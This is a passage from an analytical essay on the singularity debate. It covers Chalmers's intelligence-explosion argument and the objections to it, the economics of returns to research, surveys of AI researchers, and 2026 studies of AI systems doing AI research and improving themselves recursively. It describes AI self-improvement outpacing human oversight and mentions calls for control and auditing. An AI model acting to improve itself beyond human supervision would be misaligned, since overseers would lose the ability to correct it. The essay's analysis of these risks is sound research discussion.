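Awret describes some of the same commentaries differently. He says Greenfield argued against two premises of the emulation argument (that the brain is a machine and that people will be able to emulate it). He says Heylighen seemed to reject both as well, and that Aleksander argued that rising intelligence may bring diminishing returns in design ability. These are objections to particular steps, even if the critics didn't work through Chalmers's case for each one. Awret also says the economist Robin Hanson accepted all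 three premises, although Chalmers listed him among the mild sceptics.

Chalmers also questioned his supporters' arguments. The physicist Frank Tipler claimed that the laws of physics make a singularity inevitable, and Chalmers replied that most physicists would question several of his steps. The AI researcher Jürgen Schmidhuber thought that his own designs for self-improving programs had made good progress toward an intelligence explosion. Chalmers noted that nobody had yet got them to work in practice, and he advised caution about researchers' bold claims for their own methods.

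### Would the gains shrink?

McDermott, an AI researcher, objected that if each generation of machines improves by much less than the one before, their intelligence approaches a limit. His mathematics is right. Suppose the first machine is 10% more intelligent than people, the second is 5% more intelligent than the first, the third is 2.5% more intelligent than the second, and the gains keep halving. No machine in the series will ever be more than about 21% more intelligent than people.

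Chalmers answered that his definitions exclude this case, because they require every generation to improve by at least a fixed amount. That defeats the objection as McDermott worded it, but someone still has to show that each machine will be able to build a successor that meets the definition. Chalmers accepted this, and called the proportionality thesis the key issue.

Chalmers had a better answer to McDermott's other complaint, that no method can be extended forever. He replied that a single method only has to produce machines slightly more intelligent than humans, which would then look for new methods themselves.

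Chalmers's evidence for the proportionality thesis is thin. He points out that small differences in ability between people seem to lead to large differences in what they design, and contrasts Alan Turing, who designed a computer, with an average person, who designs nothing of importance. But Turing also had rare training and opportunities and could build on centuries of mathematics, so we can't credit the whole difference to his intelligence. Even if we could, a comparison between two people would be weak evidence about machines far more intelligent than either.

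Chalmers also argued that speed could make up for diminishing returns. He imagined a being that could do in one second what hundreds of geniuses on the Manhattan Project did in five years. Such a being would be far beyond us even if none of its individual thoughts were cleverer than a physicist's. This is a good reason to doubt that diminishing returns settle the question. But five years is about 160 million seconds, so the being would have to think about 160 million times as fast as a person to match just one of those geniuses, and faster still to match hundreds. Chalmers doesn't estimate whether hardware could ever be that fast.

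A teacher in the audience at Berkeley suggested a test of Good's original reasoning. A superteacher would be better than any existing teacher at everything teachers do, including training teachers. The superteacher could therefore train even better teachers, who could train better ones still, leading to a "teaching explosion". Hardly anyone expects that to happen, so the form of Good's argument can't establish its conclusion by itself.

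Chalmers suggested some ways the teaching version might fail. Nobody knows how to train a superteacher. A teacher who is 10% better than another may not produce pupils who teach 10% better, and the human brain limits how much any pupil can learn. Machines differ from pupils in that engineers can add memory and rewrite software, but each improvement might still be harder than the last.

Chalmers thought the prospects for a singularity might depend largely on the proportionality thesis, and he was mildly disappointed that none of the commentators had concentrated on it. The philosopher David Thorstad later examined the thesis at length.

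### Computation, bodies and understanding

Bringsjord, a philosopher, based his objection on the theory of computation. Turing described an idealised machine that can carry out any step-by-step calculation, and he proved that it cannot solve some well-defined problems. For example, no such machine can determine for every program whether it will ever stop running. Ordinary computers have the same limit.

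By Chalmers's account, Bringsjord argued that a machine with this limit could never create one without it, so ordinary AI could never lead to superintelligence. He also held that people are already above the limit, in which case AI couldn't even reach the human level.

Chalmers replied that intelligence varies enormously among systems with the same theoretical limit. If people are subject to the limit, so are mice, apes and Einstein, and Bringsjord gave no reason to think any person is near the top of the range. This reply is enough to defeat the main objection. Given enough memory and time, a home computer from the 1980s can solve the same problems in principle as a modern supercomputer, but the supercomputer is far more capable.

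Chalmers saw little reason to believe that people are above the limit. He added that if they are, the brain must be using a natural process that ordinary computers don't, and engineers might build machines that use it too. Bringsjord would need evidence of such a process and a reason nobody could copy it.

Greenfield, a neuroscientist, and Heylighen, a researcher in cybernetics, thought Chalmers had left out something essential to human intelligence. Greenfield stressed understanding and the way neurons keep adapting to new situations. In his commentary, "A brain in a vat cannot break out", Heylighen argued that a mind can't be separated from its surroundings.

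Chalmers replied that his argument doesn't require a disembodied calculator. If intelligence needs a body, people can build a robot, and if it needs a culture, they can surround the robot with other intelligent systems. They could also simulate the surroundings along with the brain. The simulation would have to include how neurons adapt, which makes the task larger without changing its nature.

This is a good answer to the claim that human-level AI is impossible. It is a weaker defense of the claim that AI++ would arrive soon after AI+, because a machine that has to learn from the physical world can't speed up everything it does. Suppose each new design takes a year of thinking and a year of building and testing. If the machine thinks a thousand times faster, the thinking takes less than nine hours, but the cycle still takes just over a year. At that rate, the 49 generations in the earlier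 example would take about half a century.

Plotnitsky, a cultural theorist, doubted that people would soon be able to emulate something as complex as the brain. Chalmers replied by pointing to his long timescale. He thought people would probably be able to simulate individual cells and their connections very well by 2100, and he allowed another century for any remaining details and one more for the body and its environment. He admitted that these "seat-of-the-pants estimates are not science". A forecast that allows three centuries is easier to defend than Vinge's, but it gives people alive today much less reason to act.

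Two sympathetic commentators, Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom, raised the objection that most changed Chalmers's case. Even if intelligence evolved on only one suitable planet in a trillion, everyone who wondered how easily it evolves would live on a planet where it had. Our existence therefore doesn't show that evolution produces intelligence easily, and engineers who imitated evolution might need the same extraordinary luck. The collider safety argument that Tegmark and Bostrom corrected had a similar fault, since nobody would have survived to notice a disaster.

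Shulman and Bostrom didn't think this defeated the evolutionary argument. Octopuses evolved considerable intelligence separately from us, which suggests that intelligence isn't such a rare accident. But Chalmers decided it was probably best to give the evolutionary argument a secondary role and rely mainly on emulation.

That decision makes the argument depend more on the next step. Emulation is the route to human-level AI that Chalmers himself had said doesn't lead to AI+ without another method. Someone convinced only by the emulation argument can expect machines as intelligent as people and still doubt that more intelligent ones will follow within decades. Chalmers would answer that researchers with thousands of fast copies of human minds would soon find another method. They might, but the emulation argument doesn't support this prediction about how research would go.

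### Undefined terms and a large exception

Before the paper came out, the philosopher Massimo Pigliucci heard Chalmers present the argument in New York and thought it was dreadful. He complained that Chalmers wouldn't define AI, AI+ or AI++, offered no reasons for his premises and left others to disprove them. He also mocked Chalmers's haircut and said Chalmers read too much science fiction.

The published paper answers much of this by defining its terms and arguing for each premise. But it defines AI++ by comparing the gap between a machine and a person with the gap between a person and a mouse, which assumes that both gaps can be measured on one scale. In the symposium, the philosopher Daniel Dennett raised a related doubt, arguing that any measure of intelligence people devise will be too centred on human beings. Chalmers replied that such a measure would at least capture something people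 care about, so an explosion in intelligence by that measure would still matter enormously.

Chalmers pointed out in 2010 that whether the argument works also depends on the scale used to measure intelligence. Suppose that successive machines score 10, 100 and 1,000 on some test, a tenfold gain each time. If we use the logarithms of the scores, they become 1, 2 and 3, so the gains fall from 100% to 50%. The same machines satisfy the proportionality thesis on the first scale but not on the second. Chalmers responds by allowing only scales that fit our ordinary idea of intelligence, but that idea is hard to apply to anything far more intelligent than a human.

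He also showed that the argument doesn't need a single scale of intelligence. It needs only an ability, such as programming, that helps a system create other systems with more of that ability, and a link between that ability and another that people care about, such as scientific reasoning. If programming ability explodes, scientific reasoning should explode with it. This largely answers the worry about defining intelligence, but it adds another uncertain step. A machine could become a superb programmer without getting much better at making peace or running a war, and Chalmers called the strength of such links an open question.

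Pigliucci's sharpest complaint was about the words "absent defeaters". If a defeater is anything that might get in the way, he said, the argument amounts to the claim that something is true unless something proves it false. This is unfair, because Chalmers's paper counts something as a defeater only if it prevents systems from using an ability they already have. However, Chalmers admitted that the line between lacking an ability and being prevented from using it is blurry. If machines stopped improving because energy ran short, we could say either that they had the ability but lacked the resources, or that they never had the ability.

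The exception also makes the conclusion less informative than it sounds. Suppose a listener gives each premise an 80% chance of being true, given that the earlier ones are true. She should then give the conclusion, with its exception, about a 51% chance. If she also sees only an even chance of avoiding every defeater, the chance of reaching superintelligence by this route falls to about 26%.

The philosopher Jesse Prinz thought a defeater was likely, because people would probably destroy themselves first, or beings running our world as a simulation would switch it off. Chalmers disputed some of the details but said he was happy with the limited conclusion. He thought the most likely defeaters were a lack of motivation or a deliberate decision to stop.

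### Nothing new, or nothing urgent

Hanson thought the conclusion was too weak to be interesting. In his commentary, he argued that historical trends alone should lead people to expect superintelligence within a few centuries. The human population doubled about every 100,000 years among foragers and about every 1,000 years among farmers. The world economy has doubled about every 15 years under industry, and another jump of the same size would make it double every few months. He added that civilisation as a whole is already as far ahead of our ancestors of 100,000 years ago at many mental tasks as they were ahead of a mouse.

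Chalmers objected that Hanson had ignored the timescale. Average IQ scores have risen by about three points a decade, and 300 years at that rate would add only 90 points, which might be enough for AI+ but not AI++. He granted that economic and cultural growth might be more powerful, but said that Hanson gave no argument for the enormous speed-up his own position required.

Hanson's argument isn't strong, because he inferred a third jump in growth from only two earlier ones. He was also considering everything a civilisation can do, whereas Chalmers was mostly thinking of individual systems. Still, it is odd to count Hanson's reply as scepticism, since he expected roughly what Chalmers expected and denied only that anyone needed a special argument to expect it. The earlier jumps might even make the idea easier to accept, because they are precedents for a sudden change in the speed of progress.

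Dennett and McDermott also suggested that there were more important things to think about. Dennett named our dependence on the internet, and McDermott named environmental catastrophe followed by nuclear war. Chalmers replied that a topic can be important even if others are more important. He wrote that if there is even a 1% chance of a singularity in the next century, at least a hundred people should be thinking hard about it, which would leave thousands to think about the internet and millions to think about the environment.

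His logic is right, and a hundred people is a modest request. But a sceptic who puts the chance at one in a billion won't accept the 1%, so the reply can persuade only people who already find the idea somewhat plausible. It also assumes that thinking about the problem now might help. Chalmers conceded that it might not, but said nobody could know without first thinking about it a good deal.

### Faith and films

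In 2012 Springer published another large exchange, *Singularity Hypotheses*, edited by Eden, Moor and colleagues. The book contains 19 essays besides the editors' own overview, with at least one short response after 17 of them. In March 2013 the AI researcher Marcus Hutter praised Eden and colleagues for the book and wrote that the singularity had finally become an "acceptable topic". Hutter was one of the four firm supporters in Chalmers's count, so he wasn't a neutral judge, but a subject with two journal issues and an academic volume had at least begun to escape the reputation trap.

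Some of the critics in the book disputed the forecast. Theodore Modis titled his essay "Why the Singularity Cannot Happen", and Alessio Plebe and Pietro Perconti proposed that progress would slow. The physicist Eric Chaisson took a position closer to Hanson's. According to Eden (2016), in *The Singularity Controversy*, he accepted that change is accelerating and that superintelligence may emerge, but saw no reason to think it more important than earlier leaps in complexity.

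Other critics wrote about why people believe in the singularity. Diane Proudfoot called her essay "Software Immortals: Science or Faith?" Selmer Bringsjord, Alexander Bringsjord and Paul Bello called theirs "Belief in The Singularity is Fideistic", meaning based on faith rather than reason.

Proudfoot compared religious promises of eternal life with the hope that people will live on as software, which she found in Kurzweil, Moravec, Bostrom and Tipler. She suggested that fear of death might explain both. In the book's printed response to her essay, Heylighen agreed with the comparison and thought it obvious that the technological hope came from the religious one. He objected mainly to her fine philosophical distinctions and didn't defend the singularity.

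Scholars of religion have made similar comparisons. Geraci and Robinson describe Geraci's argument that Moravec and Kurzweil borrowed the structure of their predictions from Jewish and Christian writings about the end of the world, such as the Book of Revelation. Kurzweil's law of accelerating returns claims that technological progress keeps speeding up. *Ray Kurzweil's manifesto of technological utopia* calls this law more a "doctrine of faith" than a description.

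These comparisons fit some versions of the singularity much better than others. Eden separates the idea that machines will become superintelligent from the idea that people will, by merging with technology and overcoming disease and ageing. The promise of immortality belongs mainly to the second idea. None of Chalmers's three premises involves eternal life, and he explicitly refused to base his forecast on trends in computer hardware.

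Chalmers did have such hopes, though. His paper discussed uploading, the transfer of a mind to a computer, at length. Pigliucci reported that in New York Chalmers also hoped that future machines might reconstruct him from brain scans, books and videos. Chalmers has written that the idea of all human history converging on a single point fascinated him as a young man.

Motives like these are legitimate evidence when we have to rely on someone's judgement. Suppose you give human-level AI by 2100 a 20% chance, and a well-informed person tells you that it is more likely than not. If they would say this 80% of the time when it is true and 20% of the time when it is false, your estimate should rise to 50%. But if hope would make them say it 60% of the time when it is false, and the 80% stayed the same, your estimate should rise only to 25%. Motives also matter for Chalmers's guess that three centuries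 would be enough to emulate a brain, because readers can't check it for themselves.

Agreement among futurists is also weaker evidence when they share the same hopes, because those who took the same story from the same religious tradition didn't reach it independently. Sceptics may have shared biases too. The members of the AAAI panel worked in a field that depends on public goodwill, which could have made them more inclined to find the warnings alarmist.

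But an idea's appeal can only weaken people's testimony for it, and the same is true of Cegłowski's comparison of superintelligence to a religion. Proudfoot similarly accepted that a psychological explanation of belief in the singularity doesn't show the hypothesis to be false.

The religious history also doesn't seem to explain the central idea of an intelligence explosion. If futurists had taken it from theology or fiction, we would expect to find it in the older works. Chalmers noticed that very few of the works discussed in the symposium focus on machines that design better machines. The closest was John Campbell's 1932 story "The Last Evolution", in which people fight off aliens by designing systems that design ever smarter systems. Religion may explain why people find the singularity thrilling or expect it to bring paradise, but it is a less likely source for Good's reasoning about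 machine design.

The charge of fideism, unlike the charge that the singularity resembles a religion, can be tested by examining the arguments. Chalmers had an argument, so he did not believe on faith alone. But his evidence for the proportionality thesis was a brief comparison between Turing and an average person, which is far too little to justify certainty about a singularity. The charge is much weaker against Chalmers's own conclusion, which was that people should take the possibility seriously.

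Associations with science fiction deserve less weight. Eden complains that critics often attack the plots of films, and sometimes attribute those plots to authors who have explicitly rejected them. Most of the book's contributors who discussed dangerous machines worried that the machines would be indifferent to us, as Huw Price did when he compared our position to that of gorillas. Showing that Terminator's robots are absurd doesn't answer this worry.

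Eden has an interest in defending a debate that he helped to organise. He reports that nobody at his conference sessions in 2009 and 2010 argued for ignoring the risks of AI, but people who held that view probably wouldn't have attended. He is still right that a critic should first find out which version of the singularity an author is defending.

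## What critics, surveys and measurements say about an intelligence explosion

Many of Chalmers's critics doubted that machines could ever match people. In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2024) grants, for the sake of argument, that general intelligence is a sensible idea and that machines may come close to human intelligence. He objects to supporters' prediction that machines will then improve themselves so fast, and for so long, that they become hundreds or thousands of times more intelligent than an average person.

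How quickly an intelligence explosion would happen depends on the growth rate. If intelligence grew by 2% a year, a thousandfold increase would take almost 350 years. If it doubled every two years, the same increase would take about twenty. Some supporters expect much faster growth. In a model by Nick Bostrom, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, has grown a thousandfold after 17.9 months and becomes infinite at 18.

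Chalmers's version is less demanding because it allows decades to get from AI+ to AI++. Doubling every two years would be fast enough. An argument that refutes Bostrom's eighteen-month figure therefore might not refute Chalmers's version.

### Extraordinary compared with what?

Thorstad begins with the demand that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence. He explains in a footnote that by "extraordinary" he means having a low prior probability. On that reading he is applying Bayes' rule, as the prince did when he heard about ice, rather than objecting that the singularity sounds weird.

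He still has to justify the low prior probability, and his best evidence is the history of fast growth. The world's population rose from 1.6 billion in 1900 to 4 billion in 1975, and a famous 1960 model predicted that it would become infinite by 2026. Forecasters now expect it to level off at about 11 billion by 2100. Many things grow quickly for a while and then slow down. That record is a reason to doubt, before looking at the details, any claim that something will keep accelerating through several orders of magnitude, whether or not the claim sounds strange.

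However, Thorstad never says how low the prior probability is, so readers can't tell how much evidence would satisfy him. A claim with a prior of 1 in 10,000 needs evidence roughly 500 times as strong as one with a prior of 1 in 20 to reach the same probability. He asks for "many excellent reasons", but a single reason would suffice if it were strong enough.

Thorstad may also be counting the same doubt twice. Growth usually slows because good ideas run out, one stage holds up the rest, or resources are limited, and he presents each of these as a separate reason for doubt. If they are also why the prior probability is low, his demand for extraordinary evidence is not a further reason for doubt.

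### When good ideas get harder to find

Thorstad compares research to fishing in a pond that nobody restocks. People catch the easy fish first, and each later catch takes longer. In the 1950s, a billion dollars of drug research, adjusted for inflation, led to more than forty approved drugs in the United States. By the 2000s, it led to less than one. The number of transistors on a computer chip doubled about every two years between 1971 and 2014, but research productivity fell eighteenfold, and companies kept up the pace only by spending far more on research. Thorstad argues that machines would face the same difficulty, because it lies in the remaining problems rather than in the researchers.

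He is right that research gets harder as the easy discoveries are used up, and many supporters of the singularity agree with him. But when machines do the research, each discovery also makes it possible to run more of them. Whether progress speeds up depends on whether the number of machines grows faster than the difficulty of the work.

Suppose AI systems do all the research at a company with a fixed number of computers. After 12 months they find a way to run on half the computing power, so the company can run twice as many of them. The table shows what happens next if each doubling of efficiency takes 1.5, 2 or 3 times as much work as the one before, assuming twice as many systems do twice as much work.

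| Work compared with the previous doubling | Time for the second doubling | Time for ten doublings | r |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times | 9 months | 3.8 years | 1.7 |
| 2 times | 12 months | 10 years | 1 |
| 3 times | 18 months | 113 years | 0.6 |

Good ideas get harder to find in every row, but the company takes less than four years to become about a thousand times as efficient in the top row and more than a century in the bottom row.

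The last column shows r, which economists call the returns to research effort. It is roughly the number of times efficiency doubles when research effort doubles. Progress accelerates if r is above 1 and fades if it is below 1.

By this measure, Thorstad's chip example supports his opponents' case. Transistor counts doubled about 21 times over those 43 years, while the effort behind each doubling rose eighteenfold. On average, each doubling took about 14% more effort than the one before, which gives an r of about 5. If chips had designed their own successors, and twice as many transistors had done twice as much designing, progress would have accelerated. Chips didn't design their successors, so the example is weak evidence about AI, but it does show that a steep fall in research productivity isn't enough to rule out an explosion.

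*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and 20 colleagues, 2026) discusses the available estimates for AI software. One analysis of three areas of AI research found central values of r between 1.2 and 1.9. In the table's terms, each doubling would take between about 1.4 and 1.8 times as much work as the last. If r stayed in that range after AI had taken over all the research, and nothing else slowed progress, the pace of progress would rise tenfold within about a year and a half.

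These estimates are shaky. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) shows that, under some simplifying assumptions, r equals the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. It also collects estimates of efficiency growth, which for the whole process of making a model include 3.5 times a year and 10 times a year. If research effort triples every year, the lower estimate gives an r of about 1.1 and the higher one about 2.1. If research effort quadruples, the lower estimate gives only 0.9. Under the lower estimate, then, whether progress accelerates or fades depends on how fast research effort grows, which people outside the companies can only guess.

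### Bottlenecks and ceilings

If one stage of a process can't be sped up, it limits how fast the whole process can go. Thorstad gives the example of an algorithm in which nine-tenths of the work can be sped up and the rest can't, so the whole algorithm can never run more than ten times as fast. He expects self-improving machines to run into many such bottlenecks, and thinks it implausible that people could make mining, construction and power generation thousands of times more efficient overnight.

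This is a strong objection to Bostrom's timetable. It is weaker against people who mean something milder by an intelligence explosion, since even a tenfold speed-up would be enormous. Chan and colleagues use the term for any acceleration that fits years of AI progress into months or less. They also focus on software improvements, which a company can make on computers it already owns, so slow mines and factories matter less to their argument.

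Software research has bottlenecks of its own, and computing power for experiments may be the most serious. Researchers test ideas by training models, often small ones. If small tests show what will work in a huge model, machines could test many ideas on existing computers. If the tests have to grow along with the largest models, the limited data available suggest that software improvements alone can't cause an explosion. Chan and colleagues think nobody yet knows which is true. Some results from very small models carry over to larger ones, but others may not.

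Training time is another limit, because a leading model can take three months or more to train. At that pace, a company that had to finish each model before starting the next could produce at most four generations a year, however capable its models were. It might get around this by repeatedly improving the same model after its main training, but Chan and colleagues say it is unclear how much improvement this allows.

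Luuk (2026), in *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence*, used a simulation to test the effect of slow experiments. In it, a researcher repeatedly picks an idea and tests it. Greater intelligence improves the choice of ideas but doesn't shorten the tests. A researcher who picks the best idea 90% of the time can therefore progress at most nine times as fast as one who picks it 10% of the time, because better choices save only the time spent testing bad ideas. Even a perfect researcher needed 902 units of time when each test took 100 units, compared with about 9 when each took one.

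The result depends heavily on the assumption that intelligence can't shorten a test. A clever researcher might design a quicker experiment or run many at once. Luuk also accepts that the limit is much weaker in purely digital work, which includes most AI research. The simulation is therefore better evidence about how fast a superintelligent machine could invent a new drug than about how fast AI could improve its own software.

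Thorstad adds that every kind of growth eventually meets physical limits. The best transistors are only about ten times as wide as an atom, and a new chip factory costs billions of dollars. But the argument for an intelligence explosion doesn't require growth to last forever. A critic has to show roughly where the limit is, because Chalmers would still be right if growth stopped when machines were a thousand times more intelligent than people.

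Cunningham and colleagues point out that if a program already gets 50% of the possible performance out of a chip, nobody can make it more than twice as efficient on that chip. AI systems might quickly find many efficiency improvements like this and then run out. People living through such a spurt could easily mistake it for the start of an intelligence explosion.

### How to measure intelligence

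Between 1972 and 2022, the number of transistors on the best chips grew about 33 million times, from 3,500 to 114 billion. Few people would say that computers became 33 million times more intelligent. Thorstad concludes that intelligence grows much more slowly than hardware. He cites research on chess, Go, weather forecasting, protein folding and the modelling of underground oil, in which exponential growth in computing power brought at best linear gains in performance.

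Chess ratings show why this is hard to interpret. On the usual scale, a player rated 400 points above another should score about ten times as many points in games between them. If a program gains 400 rating points every decade, its rating rises in a straight line, but its scoring advantage over its original version grows tenfold every decade. Chalmers had noticed the same problem with scales of intelligence.

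Supporters can't solve this by choosing whichever scale makes the curve bend upwards. Thorstad reasonably asks them to say what they mean by intelligence and why more of it would make machines better at designing machines. One answer is to measure how much a better AI system speeds up researchers' work on AI, instead of measuring intelligence.

The choice of units also affects Thorstad's criticism of Bostrom. Bostrom's equation divides the effort put into improving a machine by the effort needed for each extra unit of intelligence. To get an explosion, he assumed that each unit becomes easier to add as machines improve. He supported this with Moore's law, the regular doubling of transistor counts, and suggested that computers had kept doubling in power without much increase in effort.

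Thorstad replies that the effort rose eighteenfold, so the gains were getting harder. Each doubling did get harder, but adding a single transistor got easier, because eighteen times the effort was adding millions of times as many transistors a year. Bostrom's equation is written in terms of units, so Thorstad's correction barely affects it if transistors are the unit. The better objection is that the number of transistors doesn't measure intelligence.

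Thorstad's reply to Chalmers is more damaging. Chalmers supported his proportionality thesis by comparing Turing with an average person. As Thorstad says, this is a single observation from the beginning of computing, when the easy discoveries were still available, and it can't show that the pattern would hold through dozens of generations of machines.

Thorstad argues convincingly that Chalmers's and Bostrom's arguments do not justify substantial confidence in the singularity. He also makes the much stronger claim that its falsity "should be uncontroversial", but AI researchers disagree about whether the singularity will happen.

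### What AI researchers say when asked

In late 2023, Grace, Stewart and colleagues surveyed 2,778 people who had recently published in leading AI journals and conferences (*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, 2024). They asked 299 of these researchers how likely a short argument for an intelligence explosion was to be broadly correct. According to the argument, once AI systems do nearly all research and development, their improvements will speed up further progress, and technological progress could become more than ten times as fast within five years.

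According to AI Impacts, which ran the survey, 9% of respondents chose "quite likely", 20% "likely", 24% "about even chance", 24% "unlikely" and 23% "quite unlikely". So 53% gave the argument at least about an even chance of being right, but only 29% thought it was more likely right than wrong.

Earlier groups had given nearly the same answers. AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* reports that 54% of respondents that year, and 51% in 2016, saw at least about an even chance. Between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, ChatGPT came out and the forecast date for machines that outperform people at every task moved from 2060 to 2047, but researchers' views on what would happen next hardly changed.

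That could be sensible, since an impressive chatbot doesn't show whether research has diminishing returns. It could also mean that many of them had never thought much about the question. If people were guessing, we would expect their answers to spread across the options, and four of the five options received between 20% and 24%.

Other participants answered questions about particular dates. The median researcher gave a 20% chance of explosive technological progress within two years after machines outperform people at everything, and an 80% chance within thirty years. For AI that is vastly better than people at all professions, the figures were 10% and 60%. The typical researcher therefore doubted a sudden explosion but thought a slow one more likely than not. Thirty years is slow by Bostrom's standards and about what Chalmers had in mind.

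These percentages should not be taken literally, because only 15% of the people invited took part and small changes in wording had huge effects. When Grace and colleagues asked when machines would be able to do every task, the forecast was 2047. When they asked about every occupation, it was 2116, although a machine that can do every task can presumably do every job. The survey does show that some serious AI researchers believe in an intelligence explosion.

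Participants in the survey also estimated how much AI progress the world would have lost over the previous decade if any one input had been halved. They thought a smaller fall in the price of computing would have mattered most, and less research effort and less progress in algorithms least. If they were right, adding millions of artificial researchers to the same computers might achieve less than supporters of the intelligence explosion expect. However, so many people answered 0% or 100% that Grace and colleagues suspect some misunderstood the question.

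Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on a Hungarian news site, reports on a newer survey by AI Impacts. AI Impacts collected answers from 1,580 researchers in December 2024 but published them in September 2026, so they are already somewhat out of date. The forecast date for machines outperforming people at every task had moved earlier again, to 2042. Employees of the leading AI companies were probably underrepresented, because those companies now publish less of their research.

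In October 2026 the news site Cybernews polled 103 researchers online about AI that helps create better versions of itself with little human involvement. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports that 26% said such AI already existed and 3% said it never would. The poll is too small for the exact numbers to mean much. Neither answer settles whether an explosion will follow, because someone can believe that AI already improves itself and still doubt that the improvements will accelerate.

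### AI systems that do AI research

*Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (2026) describes how recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build better AI systems, was a futuristic idea for more than half a century. Several companies now pursue it openly. Academic interest has also grown quickly. *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion* (2026) counts 173 papers on one large research archive that had used the phrase in their title or summary by 17 October 2026. Of these, 153 appeared in 2026, including 55 in the first seventeen days of October. Researchers clearly no longer avoid the idea to protect their reputations, though its popularity doesn't make it more likely to be true.

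They have become interested mainly because of what AI companies report about their own work. Chan and colleagues cite figures from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. AI systems wrote a few percent of the company's approved code in January 2025 and more than 80% in May 2026. AI did 1% of the company's research and development with only broad human supervision in March 2026, and 26% by August. Anthropic used its own models to rate the work, so an independent check would be useful.

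Even if the 26% is accurate, it doesn't mean research has become much faster. If AI did that share of the work instantly, and people did the rest at their old pace, research would go only about 1.35 times as fast. AI systems also still make mistakes that people have to find and fix. OpenAI's GPT-6, for example, fails some debugging tasks that experienced researchers can complete in hours or days.

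Cunningham and colleagues examine whether AI contributes enough to its own development to produce a "self-sustaining acceleration", in which progress would keep speeding up without any more people, computers or other outside resources. Better algorithms make AI more capable, which helps it find still better algorithms. For this loop to sustain the acceleration, each extra point on a standard index of AI capability would have to make AI research at least 15% more productive. Using reports of how much AI speeds up engineers' work, they estimate the actual gain at around 9%.

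The loop is therefore about 60% as strong as it would have to be to sustain itself. Suppose an improvement in AI speeds up research enough to produce a second that is 0.6 times as large, and each later improvement is also 0.6 times the size of the one before. The improvements shrink and add up to 2.5 times the first. If each were instead 1.2 times as large as the one before, they would keep growing until something stopped them.

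*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) uses a similar number, which works like the reproduction number of an epidemic. Progress can be rapid while the number is below 1, because companies can also buy more computers and hire more people. The number can also pass 1 before anybody notices an acceleration. The pace of new models is therefore a poor guide to whether an explosion has begun.

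The 9% figure is very uncertain. Engineers may misjudge how much AI helps them, and Cunningham and colleagues call the figure a back-of-the-envelope calculation. They also say it has been rising, so they don't rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

This is compatible with the estimates of r between 1.2 and 1.9 because the two calculations describe different situations. Those estimates imply acceleration only if AI does all the research, so that doubling its efficiency doubles the workforce. The 9% describes the present, when people still do much of the work. Chan and colleagues agree that AI hasn't reached the threshold yet and think it is getting closer. Some extrapolations, which they call tentative, suggest that AI could complete research projects lasting several months by the middle of 2028.

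Their paper has unusually prominent backers, including Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, pioneers of modern AI, as well as Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Jack Clark of Anthropic. Company employees have an interest in making their products sound powerful, but they also know things about them that outsiders don't, and here they are asking governments to supervise their employers more closely. Eric Horvitz, another co-author, set up the panel that in 2009 reported overall scepticism about an intelligence explosion. He and his co-authors now say that preparing for one should be an urgent priority, while accepting that it may not happen.

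Cunningham and colleagues are more cautious about the reasoning. They criticise Good for writing that an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow once machines could design better machines. It might not follow even if AI did all the research, because ideas could get harder to find faster than the machines improved. Good left out how quickly ideas get harder to find, which is the factor varied in the table above.

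### Could AI be a normal technology?

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor offer one of the best-known alternatives. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) summarises their view as saying that even AI with human-level general abilities may be a "normal technology", with effects that are profound but no larger than those of the internet or the smartphone. Societies would have time to adapt without great disruption.

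This view can be right even if AI research speeds up greatly. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish the narrow abilities that help AI improve algorithms from the broad abilities that matter to the rest of the economy. A computer can check in minutes whether a program runs faster, so AI can practise that kind of work millions of times. Business plans and new teaching methods are harder to evaluate. AI could therefore become superhuman at making AI more efficient while improving much more slowly at running a company or a school.

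Chan and colleagues accept part of this. They say that even AI that surpasses people at everything might not speed up technology much, because scientists would still have to run experiments, manufacturers would need unusual materials and everyone would have to follow regulations. A hospital patient might then notice little change for years after an explosion began inside an AI company.

The comparison with the internet makes the argument more persuasive by giving people a precedent, but it may be the wrong one. The internet helped the engineers who were improving it, as better chips help chip designers, but people still did most of the thinking. The internet may be a good guide if AI systems continue to do a quarter of the research behind their successors, but it will be a poor one if they come to do nearly all of it.

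### Objections that evidence could answer

A company could test the objection that experiments will always need more computing power by taking the improvements its AI systems find in small models and trying them in its largest. If 90 out of 100 worked, sceptics would have to give up most of the objection. If only 10 worked, supporters would have to explain how a fixed number of computers could be enough for an intelligence explosion.

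We can test other objections in much the same way. The objection that good ideas are running out is a claim about r. Critics who think certain parts of the work will always need people can name those parts, and others can watch whether AI learns to do them. Supporters also risk being proved wrong if they say what they expect. If AI did nearly all of the research for several years and progress didn't speed up, they should conclude that an explosion is much less likely than they thought.

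Someone who rejects an intelligence explosion because it sounds like the plot of a film can't name any such result, because the idea would sound just as film-like to them if r were 0.5 or 1.9. The same is true of someone who only calls the idea a religion, since its believers would be just as fervent at either value.

Thorstad's demand for extraordinary evidence could be a reasoned objection or a reaction to how strange the claim sounds. If he bases his low prior probability on how often rapid growth has slowed down, measurements of AI research can raise it, and enough of them would meet his demand. He can't be blamed for not discussing these measurements, since most didn't exist when he wrote, but someone who repeats his demand in 2026 has less excuse for ignoring them.

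The companies hold most of the useful numbers. Cunningham and colleagues list what they would need, including how much each company spends on human researchers, on experiments and on running AI systems that do research. They found no public data on the last of these. Chan and colleagues suggest that governments consider requiring companies to report such figures to the authorities and to independent auditors.
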